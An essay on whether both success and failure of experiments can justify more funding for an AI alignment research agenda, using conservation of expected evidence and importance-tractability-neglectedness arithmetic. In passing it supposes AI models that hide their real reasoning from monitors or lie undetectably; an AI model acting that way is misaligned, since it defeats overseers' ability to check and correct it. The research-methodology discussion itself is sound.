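# Can both success and failure count in favour of an alignment research agenda? Conservation of expected evidence and research priorities

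## What is being judged when a research agenda is appraised?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers group their projects into research agendas, each with a shared method and a claim about how that method will make AI systems safer. Money, computing power and researchers' time are scarce, so people have to choose between agendas, and experimental results should inform the choice.

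Critics sometimes complain that supporters of a research agenda ask for more money whatever their experiments show. If an experiment succeeds, supporters say the approach is working and deserves more funding, and if it fails, they say the problem is harder than anyone thought and so needs more funding. If both results lead to the same request, it is hard to see why anyone needed to run the experiment.

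Versions of this complaint appear in the wider argument about AI risk. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, objected to people who "want to have things both ways". He said they grow more worried when alignment fails but learn nothing when it goes well. His example was Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot: anyone who took Sydney as a bad sign should take the absence of later Sydneys as a good one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the harsher charge that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, hold a theory that explains data only after the fact. Both criticisms concern beliefs about how dangerous or difficult AI is. A decision to fund an agenda also depends on what the money would achieve, so the complaint is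 harder to settle for agendas than for beliefs.

### Who chooses, and between what

Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists dozens of agendas and gives most of them a "theory of change", an account of how the work is supposed to help. Arb calls the review shallow, having spent about two hours on each entry, but it shows how much these accounts differ. Researchers in chain-of-thought monitoring look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Their plan relies on that reasoning accurately recording how the model reached its answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its overseers and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. The same finding can therefore affect these agendas differently. Proof that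 models hide their real reasoning would weaken the case for monitoring but do little harm to the case for control, which already allows for deceptive models.

Several kinds of people make the choice. AI companies assign staff and computing power, though their leaders don't always decide who works on what. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Foundations and governments make grants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund with other governments, companies and philanthropists. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the institute, put the fund at £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million. The sum had grown to £27 million by the first awards, which went to 60 teams from more than 800 applications, or about one in thirteen (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety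 Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Expert groups publish lists of what they think deserves attention, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Individual researchers also decide what to spend the next few years on, and this may be the most common of these decisions.

### Prior, posterior and expected value

Suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for AI models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags false statements that the model has the information to recognise as false. A funder thinks the method has a 40 per cent chance of working on powerful future models. That figure is the funder's prior, the probability they give a claim before they know a result.

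The team then tests the detector on a small model it has trained to lie. It agrees beforehand that catching nine lies in ten will count as success and anything less as failure. The funder estimates that a method with a future would pass this test three times in four, and one without a future would pass one time in three. Of thirty such proposals, twelve would have a future, and nine of those would pass. Of the other eighteen, six would pass. Nine of the fifteen that pass have a future, so the funder's probability should be 60 per cent after a success. Three of the fifteen that fail have a future, so it should be 20 per cent after a failure. The two results are equally likely, so these posteriors (the probabilities after each result) average back to 40 per cent, as the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* requires.

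Supporters of alignment work often warn, rightly, against reading too much into a good result. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wished that safety research were as simple as car testing, where a good test result means that things are probably fine, and gave four reasons why apparent success with AI can mislead. In the lie-detector case, suppose that twelve of the eighteen hopeless methods would pass, instead of six. A success now raises the funder's confidence only from 40 to 43 per cent, and a failure lowers it only to 33. The warning makes success weaker evidence for the agenda, but it doesn't turn failure into evidence for it.

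Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal in value to the certainty of solving a tenth of it. The organisation acknowledges that this ignores risk aversion but considers it a good approximation.

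### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Much of the money for alignment has come from people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Its usual tool for comparing problems dates from about 2013. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) proposed asking about every cause what the problem is, what could be done about it and who else is working on it. It wanted causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low for their importance and tractability. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving, now a major funder of alignment research.

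Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) still uses the same three criteria. Importance is how much good would come from solving the problem. According to 80,000 Hours, cancer causes about 8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7 per cent, so ending cancer would do more good. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in work would solve. Coefficient Giving's example is lead poisoning in Bangladesh, where blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 per cent after a study found lead in turmeric and the local authorities acted. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding, so an extra million dollars would increase tuberculosis funding by a far larger proportion.

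In this form the criteria are a checklist. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, turned them into quantities in late 2014, and EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the resulting ratios. The right-hand column below applies these ratios to the lie detector, assuming that a complete solution to undetected lying by AI models would be worth $1 billion and that the world spends $20 million a year on the problem. Spending 1 per cent more would solve 0.125 per cent of the problem if the method has a future and none of it otherwise. With a 40 per cent chance that the method has a future, the expected figure is 0.05 per cent.

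| Factor | Ratio | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ per cent of problem solved | $10 million per 1 per cent |
| Tractability | per cent of problem solved ÷ per cent increase in resources | 0.05 |
| Neglectedness | per cent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | 1 per cent per $200,000 |

Multiplying the three cancels "per cent of problem solved" and "per cent increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, in this case $2.50. That number is the agenda's priority, or the expected good done by the next grant.

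Cotton-Barratt also reached the three factors from another direction. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt modelled research whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. The simplest version of the result is

good per dollar = *B* × *p* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)),

where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, *z* is total spending so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. *B* plays the part of importance and 1/*R* of neglectedness, and the rest is tractability. For nuclear fusion he guessed at a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and an even chance of success within a hundred times the effort so far. That gives about $22 of benefit per dollar.

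The formula allows a rough check on the argument that a failure makes a problem more deserving by showing that it is harder. Suppose a failed experiment persuades everyone that an even chance of achieving fusion requires a thousand times the effort so far, rather than a hundred. The return falls from $22 to about $14. Extra difficulty therefore lowers the return, though less than proportionally, because the formula uses the logarithm of the effort required. If the failure instead cuts the chance of success from 50 to 5 per cent, the return falls to about $2.

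This tool can mislead in two ways when applied to research agendas. First, 80,000 Hours points out that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it, and that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. A fair appraisal therefore has to use the same definition before and after the result. Second, averages of importance and tractability are safe to multiply only if the two are uncorrelated, and a single experiment may well change a funder's view of both. The essay *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a mastermind who flips a coin to choose between a practically impossible puzzle that pays $1,000 and a trivially easy one that pays $1. The average prize is about $500 (the essay has an extra zero) and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, which suggests that an attempt is worth $250. It is actually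 worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve.

### The next grant and the total budget

In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt distinguished absolute priority, how much the world should spend on something in total, from marginal priority, how much good the next unit of spending does. The complaint about agendas is persuasive partly because it confuses the two. "Priority" here means only marginal priority.

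The amount humanity should invest in a problem and the value of the next contribution can move in opposite directions. Wiblin (2017), in *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it*, described two people who disagree about a grave risk. One thinks that each extra worker achieves a great deal, but that a hundred or so would finish the job. The other thinks that each extra worker achieves a tenth as much, but that more work would remain useful almost indefinitely. The second person may want the world to invest 10,000 times as much, yet should expect less from the next person who joins. So learning that a problem is harder can justify more total spending on it without showing that the next grant will do more good than previously thought. A reader of Wiblin's post pointed out that if hundreds of others are about to join, they may well solve the easy problem without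 help, and the hard one is then the better choice for a newcomer.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that an agenda deserves money whatever the experiment shows might mean any of these:

- The agenda is still worth funding after either result.
- The agenda is more worth funding after either result than it was before.
- Each result is a reason to fund the agenda.

An agenda is still worth funding if its priority is above the funding bar, the level above which a funder pays. Suppose the bar for the lie detector is $1 of good per dollar. Success raises the chance that the method has a future to 60 per cent and the priority to $3.75 per dollar. Failure lowers them to 20 per cent and $1.25. The funder pays in both cases, while still treating the failure as bad news.

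This is often what supporters need, and it is often justified. Coefficient Giving makes multi-year commitments when it launches a fund, and now gives tractability somewhat less weight than before, because work that looks hopeless in year two may look feasible in year five. It also reviews its funds and sometimes winds them down, which matters because repeated failures make continued support harder to justify. If the lie detector fails a second, independent test of the same kind, the chance that it has a future drops to about 9 per cent and the priority to about 54 cents, below the bar.

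Showing that the agenda is *more* worth funding after either result is much harder. The priority would have to rise above $2.50 in both cases, and in the example it rises only after a success. An outside change could raise it in both cases. Suppose other funders pull out during the test and yearly spending on the problem drops from $20 million to $5 million. Each extra dollar is then a four times larger proportional increase, so if nothing else changes, the priority is $15 after a success and $5 after a failure.

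Even then, the failure is not a reason to fund the agenda. If nobody had run the test, the priority would have been $10 after the other funders left, and the failure lowered it to $5. A result is a reason to fund the agenda only if knowing it makes the case for funding stronger than not knowing it.

The claims to test are that an agenda's priority rises after either result and that each result is a reason to fund it. If a result counts as a reason when it raises the probability that the agenda's method works, conservation of expected evidence applies directly. Priority is less straightforward, because it also depends on how much the problem matters and who else is funding it.

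## Why can no experiment be expected to raise confidence in an agenda?

A person's confidence before an experiment is already the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result. If one result would raise it, another must lower it. The proof takes two lines. Let *H* be the claim that an agenda's method will scale, meaning that it will still work on much more powerful AI models, and let *E* be the event that an experiment succeeds. Then

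P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*)

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

The first line splits the cases in which the method scales into those where the experiment succeeds and those where it fails. The second line rewrites each part with a conditional probability: P(*H* | *E*), the probability of *H* given *E*, is the posterior after a success. Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. It makes the prior a weighted average of the two posteriors, so the prior must lie between them, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. Rearranging the second line gives a form that is easier to use:

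chance of success × rise after success = chance of failure × fall after failure.

The law holds for any number of results. If an experiment produces a score between 0 and 100, the posteriors still average to the prior. If some scores would raise confidence, others must lower it.

The law of total expectation extends this from probabilities to any quantity with an average. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each result, weighted by the probability of that result, so they cannot expect every result to show that a problem is harder than they thought. Suppose a funder thinks that a method needs ten more years of work, gives an experiment an 80 per cent chance of success, and would cut the estimate to eight years after a success. The funder must then raise the estimate to eighteen years after a failure.

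### A method that will probably pass

Suppose a funder is 60 per cent confident that a method will scale, gives the next experiment an 80 per cent chance of success, and would be 70 per cent confident after a success. An 80 per cent chance of a 10-point rise is an expected gain of 8 points, which the expected loss from failure must balance. Since failure has only a 20 per cent chance, it must lower the funder's confidence by 40 points, from 60 per cent to 20.

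Of 100 agendas in this position, 60 have a method that will scale and 40 don't. The experiment has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding if the method will scale and a 60 per cent chance if it won't, so 56 good methods and 24 bad ones pass. Of the 80 that pass, 56 will scale, which is 70 per cent. Of the 20 that fail, only 4 will scale, which is 20 per cent. Passing is weak evidence that a method will scale and failing is strong evidence that it won't, because most bad methods pass and very few good ones fail.

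The counts also limit how much a success can raise confidence. Eighty agendas pass but only 60 have a method that scales, so even if all 60 pass, confidence after a success can't exceed 75 per cent. A funder contradicts themselves if they start at 60 per cent, think success is 80 per cent likely, and say that a success would make them 90 per cent sure.

Now suppose a supporter argues that a failure would also raise confidence, to 65 per cent. For the average to stay at 60 per cent, a success would have to lower confidence to just under 59 per cent. If the supporter insists on 70 per cent after a success and 65 per cent after a failure, the average is 69 per cent, and the supporter should have been that confident before the experiment.

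Promises of future success also give a funder no reason to become more confident in an agenda. If the funder already thinks success is 80 per cent likely, an applicant's prediction of success should not raise that estimate.

### From witch trials to the reflection principle

People recognised the error long before anyone stated the rule. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit, anonymously published the *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the conduct of witch trials. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an extract in English translation, follows an accused woman called Gaia. If she has led an evil life, the judges treat that as evidence of guilt, but they treat a good life as evidence too, because witches supposedly take care to appear virtuous. If she is afraid in prison, they say she has a guilty conscience, and if she is calm, they say that is typical of witches. If someone hears of a denunciation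 and runs away, they take it as proof of guilt, and if the person stays, they say the devil is holding them there.

By the law of total probability, if a good life makes witchcraft more likely, an evil life must make it less likely, which no judge would have accepted. A judge who heard one case at a time never had to face this contradiction, because each woman had led only one kind of life. Yudkowsky noted in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that Spee had heard the confessions of many condemned women and so could see every branch of the argument. Someone who reads a research team's explanation of a failed experiment is closer to the judge's position. They see how the team interpreted failure but have to guess how it would have interpreted success, unless the team wrote that down beforehand.

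Spee also argued that a confession under torture should count only if it contained things that no innocent person could know or say. Torture made the innocent confess as well as the guilty, so a confession alone proved nothing. Likewise, passing an experiment proves nothing about a method if a hopeless method would pass as easily as a good one.

Spohn (2023) traces the general rule to the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Spohn stated the rule in 1978, as did Goldstein in 1983, under the name "iteration principle". In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, the reflection principle. People who know what probability they will give a claim tomorrow should give it that probability today. Those who don't know should use the average of the probabilities they might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

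Van Fraassen first defended the principle with an argument about bets. A supporter might be 60 per cent confident that a method will scale, and certain to be 70 per cent confident next month whatever an experiment shows. If a ticket pays $100 if the method scales, the supporter will think $60 a fair price today and sell one, then buy it back next month for $70, which will seem fair by then. The supporter loses $10 whether or not the method scales.

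In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) no longer wanted to rest the case on betting, because that argument relied on a possibly oversimplified theory of decision. He instead described a weather forecaster who announces in the evening a 50 per cent chance of rain. Yet under the forecaster's own procedures, every possible set of overnight data would bring the morning figure below 20 per cent. The procedures are plainly faulty, because listeners take the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one.

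Van Fraassen drew a weaker principle from this, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. It doesn't involve averages, and it applies to people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. That matters for research funding, where people can reasonably object that figures such as 60 per cent are invented. A supporter who will only say "fairly confident" still can't expect every result to leave them more than fairly confident. The principle has disputed exceptions, which Briggs (2009) sorts into six types in *Distorted Reflection*, including cases where people expect to forget things or to reason badly.

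Yudkowsky gave the rule its current name in August 2007. One of his examples was the wartime claim that a lack of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who believed that, he wrote in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, would have to treat actual sabotage as evidence against a fifth column. He thought the rule should be a relief because people don't have to work out how every possible result might support their theory.

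### Good news can be predictable

The alignment researcher Abram Demski explained in 2019, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that people can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move without breaking the rule. Someone who is almost sure that a universal law is true will probably see no counterexample tomorrow, and their confidence will then rise slightly. There is also a small chance that they will see one and abandon the law. They can predict the direction of the change with great confidence, but the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out on average.

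The funder in the 60 per cent example is in the same position, with an 80 per cent chance of becoming more confident. Across 100 such agendas, 80 funders would gain 10 points each and 20 would lose 40 points each, so the gains and losses both total 800. A supporter who reports growing confidence year after year may therefore be honest, since one should expect steady good news from a method that probably works. A better check is how far the supporter's confidence falls on the rare occasions when an experiment fails. Something is wrong if it has been rising by 10 points after each success but drops by only 5 after a failure.

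Worry can fall just as predictably. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's chatbot will fail badly in public within a year, with the failure equally likely at any time. After six months without a failure, the critic's estimate should fall to about 11 per cent. The critic could have predicted at the start that this drop was the most likely outcome and still been right to start at 20 per cent.

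Demski corrected a second misreading by saying that "yes" requires only the possibility of silence, meaning that a test can support a claim even if it could not have refuted it. His example was checking whether he was awake. When awake, he could look around, think carefully and conclude that he was. When dreaming, he almost never managed to make the check, so he never learned from it that he was asleep. It was still a good check, because the possibility of not making the observation balances the evidence.

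Outsiders often have to judge alignment research this way, because a team may announce its successes and keep quiet about its failures. Suppose a funder in the 60 per cent example doesn't know whether a team has run its experiment, and thinks the odds are even. The chance of an announcement is then 40 per cent, and an announcement would raise the funder's confidence to 70 per cent. If none comes, confidence should fall to about 53 per cent. This is a much smaller fall than after a known failure, because the team may not have run the experiment. But if the funder later learns that the team did run it and would have announced a success, confidence should fall to 20 per cent.

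### Does a failure tell us little?

When an experiment fails, supporters of the method often say that we learn little from it, because success was always unlikely. This can be true. They less often claim that the failure makes the method more likely to work.

Suppose a funder gives a method a 30 per cent chance of scaling and an experiment a 10 per cent chance of success, and that a success would raise confidence in the method to 75 per cent. That 45-point rise has a one in ten chance of happening, so it adds 4.5 points on average. Failure has a nine in ten chance, so a drop of only 5 points, to 25 per cent, cancels the average gain. These figures imply that the experiment succeeds a quarter of the time if the method scales and about one time in twenty-eight if it doesn't. Even a good method will usually fail such a test, so a single failure is weak evidence against it.

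The defence wears out with use. If the team runs further experiments of the same kind, each failure multiplies the odds that the method will scale by seven-ninths:

| Failures in a row | Confidence that the method will scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 11% |

After five failures, nearly two-thirds of the original confidence is gone, although no single failure lowered it by more than 5 percentage points. Anyone who dismisses each failure as uninformative and goes back to 30 per cent every time will miss this decline.

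Five failures shouldn't surprise the funder, since the chance of them was about 65 per cent at the start. A success would still multiply the odds by seven, so if the sixth attempt worked, confidence would rise from 11 per cent to 46, well above the original 30. A long-shot agenda can fail most of the time and still deserve support, as long as its backers' confidence falls a little with every failure.

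The table assumes that the experiments are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the method will scale, knowing one result wouldn't help predict the next. Real experiments may share a fault. If a team runs all five on the same badly trained model, five failures may provide little more evidence than one. The team can fairly say this in the agenda's defence, but five successes on the same unusual model would also provide little more evidence than one, so the team couldn't present them as five separate confirmations.

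### What it costs to blame the test

After a failure, supporters may say that the experiment was a poor test of the method. If failure would lower confidence only slightly, then by the rearranged rule, the chance of success multiplied by the rise in confidence after success must also be small. This means either that success was unlikely or that it would have been weak evidence for the method.

The table below applies this to three experiments, each run by a team whose method has a 60 per cent chance of scaling. The first is the experiment worked through above.

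| Experiment | Chance of success if the method scales | Chance of success if it doesn't | Overall chance of success | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 93% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Uninformative | 83% | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Very hard | 15% | 2.5% | 10% | 90% | 57% |

A team that gave itself an 80% chance of passing, and then says that failing should lower confidence in its agenda by only 10 points, is describing the uninformative experiment. It has to accept that passing would have raised confidence by only 2.5 points. If its grant application described success as an important milestone, either the application or the excuse is wrong. A team that says the test was very hard can still claim that success would have been impressive, but it should have told the funder to expect failure.

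When a method fails on a small model, its supporters often reply that small models are nothing like the powerful ones they care about. If the difference makes the small model's result irrelevant, a success would have been irrelevant too. If small models are a harder case, the failure is weak evidence against the method, and a success would have been strong evidence for it. If they are an easier case, the failure is especially strong evidence against it. This reply doesn't help the supporters until they say whether small models are a harder or an easier case, and they can't choose between the two after seeing the result.

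Sometimes a team discovers afterwards that an experiment was broken, and it is then right to disregard the result. But it introduces a bias if it looks for faults only after failures. Suppose that one experiment in four is broken, that a broken one succeeds 80 per cent of the time whatever the method is like, and that the rest are like the informative experiment in the table. The team checks every failure, finds that a quarter of them came from broken experiments, and returns to 60 per cent confidence in those cases. But a quarter of its successes also came from broken experiments, and it hasn't checked those, so an unchecked success should raise its confidence only to 67.5 per cent. If the team goes to 70 per cent anyway, its confidence will rise by 2 points per experiment on average, purely because it checks only its failures.

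A funder should similarly discount skilful explanations. Demski recommends asking how convincing a case to expect from someone determined to make it, and then reacting only to the difference between that and the actual case. Supporters of almost any agenda can find something to say in its defence after a failure, so a funder should become more confident only if the explanation is better than the funder would have expected from supporters of a hopeless method.

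Supporters can also change the claim, whereas the rule applies only when both estimates are about the same claim. Suppose they say before the experiment that the method has a 60 per cent chance of scaling, and after a failure that the method, perhaps with modifications, has a 55 per cent chance. The second claim is broader, so it was always more likely to be true than the original. If it had a 75 per cent chance beforehand, the failure lowered its probability by 20 points, rather than the 5 that the two figures suggest.

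None of this requires bad faith. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found, in laboratory experiments and in data from sports betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The paper didn't study research grants, but the pattern fits the complaint about alignment agendas fairly well. When a method will probably pass, success is weak evidence and failure is strong evidence. Suppose that people in the 60 per cent example go to 75 per cent after a success, instead of 70, and to 30 per cent after a failure, instead of 20. Their average confidence afterwards is 66 per cent, which breaks the rule that it should stay at 60.

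When a test is unlikely to succeed, the same habit lowers average confidence. Failure is then the weak evidence, and people overreact to it and underreact to success. If they drop from 30 per cent to 20 after a failure, instead of 25, and rise only to 60 per cent after a success, instead of 75, their average confidence falls to 24 per cent. Funders who make this mistake will be too patient with agendas that usually pass their tests and will give up too early on those that usually fail.

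## Can priority rise both ways if success shows tractability and failure shows importance?

A supporter can accept the rule about confidence and still defend asking for more money after either result, because priority depends on several factors and one experiment can bear on more than one of them. If the lie detector passes its test, the method looks more likely to work, so tractability goes up. If it fails, the method looks weaker, but the funder also learns that models can hide their lies from a tool built to find them. Undetected lying is then a bigger danger than previously thought, and solving it would do more good, so importance goes up. Because a different factor rises in each case, the supporter has an honest reason to value the work more after either result, without any single belief rising both times.

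This is right that success can raise tractability and failure can raise importance, but it leaves out the opposite effects. The current estimate of importance is also an average over the possible results, so if failure would raise it, success must lower it. A success would show that lies are easier to catch than people feared, and therefore less dangerous. A consistent supporter expects one factor to rise and the other to fall after each result, so the effect on priority depends on how the two changes combine.

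### The expected value of a fixed grant

Suppose the next grant would pay for extending the lie detector to larger models. The funder's estimate of the good it would do obeys the law of total expectation, so the estimate before the test lies between the estimates after success and after failure, and it can't rise in both cases. This holds however many factors went into the estimate and whichever of them changed. The essay *Evaluation frameworks* describes importance, tractability and neglectedness as a proxy for the good that extra money does, and says we don't care about them on their own.

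The lie detector's priority was $2.50 of good per dollar before the test, $3.75 after a success and $1.25 after a failure. Suppose a supporter argues that $1.25 is too low, because a failure would also show that the danger is greater, and proposes $2. With even odds of success, either the figure after a success must fall to $3, or the figure before the test should have been about $2.88. If the supporter wants $2.80 after a failure and keeps the starting figure at $2.50, a success must lower the priority to $2.20.

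The defence fails for a fixed grant, meaning one that pays for the same work whatever the result. If the researchers can instead choose their next step after seeing the result, that choice adds value of its own.

### Multiplying the averages

Many funders and advisers estimate each factor separately and multiply, rather than estimating expected value directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this for 105 areas of AI safety research in *Expert Survey* (2025). Fifty-three specialists rated the areas they knew on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability and called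 the product "promise".

A score like this is generally not an expected value, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. The argument about fixed grants therefore doesn't apply to it, and a supporter might hope the score could rise after either result.

Suppose an agenda has an importance of 10 (in millions of dollars, as for the lie detector) and a tractability of 0.3. The experiment has even odds of success and doesn't affect neglectedness.

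| | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| After a success | 8 | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| After a failure | 12 | 0.15 | 1.8 |

Averaged over success and failure, each factor equals its starting value, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The failure raises importance by a fifth but halves tractability, so the score falls by 40 per cent. A failure could raise the score above 3 only if it raised importance above 20. To keep the average unchanged, importance would then have to be negative after a success, which would mean that solving the problem did harm.

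If failure is less likely, importance can jump that far after a failure without turning negative after a success. Suppose a failure has a one in five chance, and would raise importance to 22 and lower tractability to 0.15. After a success, importance must then be 7 and tractability 0.3375. The failure raises the score to 3.3, but the success lowers it to about 2.4. As long as success raises only tractability and failure raises only importance, no choice of numbers makes the score rise after both.

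### The proof

Let the possible results have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, which add up to 1. Take any one factor, such as importance. Call its value before the experiment *m* and its values after the results *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, all positive. Conservation requires that

*m* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ.

The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln *t* is never more than *t* − 1 for any positive number *t*. (The line *t* − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at *t* = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.) Putting *x*ᵣ/*m* in place of *t* gives, for each result *r*,

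ln(*x*ᵣ/*m*) ≤ *x*ᵣ/*m* − 1.

Now multiply each of these inequalities by the probability of its result and add them up. The right-hand side becomes *m*/*m* − 1, which is zero, so

*p*₁ ln(*x*₁/*m*) + *p*₂ ln(*x*₂/*m*) + … + *p*ₙ ln(*x*ₙ/*m*) ≤ 0.

Undoing the logarithms gives

*x*₁^*p*₁ × *x*₂^*p*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*p*ₙ ≤ *m*.

The left-hand side is the weighted geometric mean of the factor's later values. By Jensen's inequality, it can't exceed their ordinary weighted average, *m*.

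The same inequality holds for every factor. Since all the numbers are positive, we can multiply the inequalities together. On the right, the product is the score before the experiment, *S*. On the left, we can group the terms by result, and the product of all the factors after result *r* is the score after that result, *S*ᵣ. So

*S*₁^*p*₁ × *S*₂^*p*₂ × … × *S*ₙ^*p*ₙ ≤ *S*.

If every later score were higher than *S*, the left-hand side would also be higher than *S*, because the probabilities add up to 1. That contradicts the inequality, so the score can't rise after every result. By the same reasoning, if any result raises the score, some other result must lower it.

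In the table above, the geometric mean of 8 and 12 is about 9.8, just under 10, and that of 0.45 and 0.15 is about 0.26, under 0.3. The product of these two means is about 2.55, which is below 3 and equals the geometric mean of the two later scores, 3.6 and 1.8.

The proof works for any number of factors and results, whether or not the factors are independent. The factors must be positive, though, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Suppose two results are equally likely, and each of two factors goes to 3.1 after one result and −1.1 after the other. Each factor averages 1, but their product is 9.61 or 1.21, both above the starting score of 1. To use this exception, a supporter would have to argue that one result would show both that solving the problem does harm and that the work makes the problem worse.

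Some scores add ratings instead of multiplying factors. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, describes how 80,000 Hours rates each factor on a logarithmic scale and adds up the ratings. If a funder rates each factor by averaging the ratings it might deserve, the total is also an average, and conservation applies to it directly. St Jules's own concern is that this method undervalues long shots. A 10 per cent chance of a billion and a 90 per cent chance of a million average about 101 million, but averaging their logarithms gives about 2 million.

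In the survey's promise scores, importance has even less room to offset a fall in tractability, because the scale stops at 5. The specialists gave understanding the mechanisms behind language models' reasoning an average of 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, so a failed experiment couldn't raise its importance rating. Eliciting latent knowledge, the search for ways to make a model report what it knows, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, which multiply to a promise score of about 13.8. If a failure took half a point off its tractability, importance would have to rise to 5.02 to make up for it. These are rough measures of importance and tractability, since they are ratings of agreement from only three or four people for the first area and eight for the second.

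### A rise on failure, or a fall on both

The proof allows a failure to raise the score if a success lowers it, and it also allows both results to lower the score. The table gives an example of each, starting again from an importance of 10, a tractability of 0.3 and even odds.

| Importance after success / failure | Tractability after success / failure | Score after success | Score after failure |
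|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 11 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| 5 / 15 | 0.45 / 0.15 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the first row, the experiment provides a lot of evidence about the size of the problem and very little about the method. A test that mainly measured how often models lie might be an example. A supporter can then reasonably ask for more money after a failure, provided they would have asked for less after a success. Few grant applicants promise to do so, but a funder could ask for that promise before the experiment starts.

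In the second row, the funder is sure to be disappointed, which looks odd but requires only a large swing in importance. Suppose tractability will be 0.45 after a success and 0.15 after a failure. A success then raises the score as long as importance after a failure would be below about 13.3. Between 13.3 and 20, both results lower the score. A failure would raise it only above 20, where importance after a success would be negative. So as the supporter claims that a failure would reveal greater importance, a success stops raising the score before a failure starts to raise it.

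### Correlated factors

A funder who knows that the score will fall from 3 to 2.25 whatever happens should not have started at 3. The mistake lies in the multiplication. Importance is high in exactly the cases where tractability is low, and separate averages hide this. The correct relation is

average of the product = product of the averages + covariance.

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and it is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In the second row of the table it is −0.75, so if the experiment settles both factors, the expected value is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 before the experiment, and neither result changes it. In the original example the covariance is −0.3, so the expected value before the experiment is 2.7. Success raises it to 3.6 and failure lowers it to 1.8, and the two changes balance.

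The defence faces a difficulty because it assumes that importance and tractability are negatively correlated, so that the experiment will show the problem to be either tractable but less important or important but less tractable. Anyone who believes this should think that multiplying average importance by average tractability overestimated the problem's priority even before the experiment began.

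St Jules warns that multiplying averages overstates cost-effectiveness when the factors are negatively correlated and understates it when they are positively correlated, with no fixed limit on the error. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have an importance of 100 and a tractability of 0.01, or an importance of 1 and a tractability of 1. The product is 1 in both cases, but multiplying the averages gives 25.5. An experiment that revealed which case holds would cut the score from 25.5 to 1 either way.

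St Jules thinks AI may be a real case of correlated factors, because how powerful AI becomes probably affects both how much alignment matters and how hard it is. The direction of the correlation is uncertain. If more powerful systems also helped researchers align them, importance and tractability might rise together, and multiplying their averages would undervalue the work. A success might then give an importance of 12 and a tractability of 0.45, for a score of 5.4, and a failure might give 8 and 0.15, for a score of 1.2. The average score rises from 3 to 3.3, but a failure still lowers the score.

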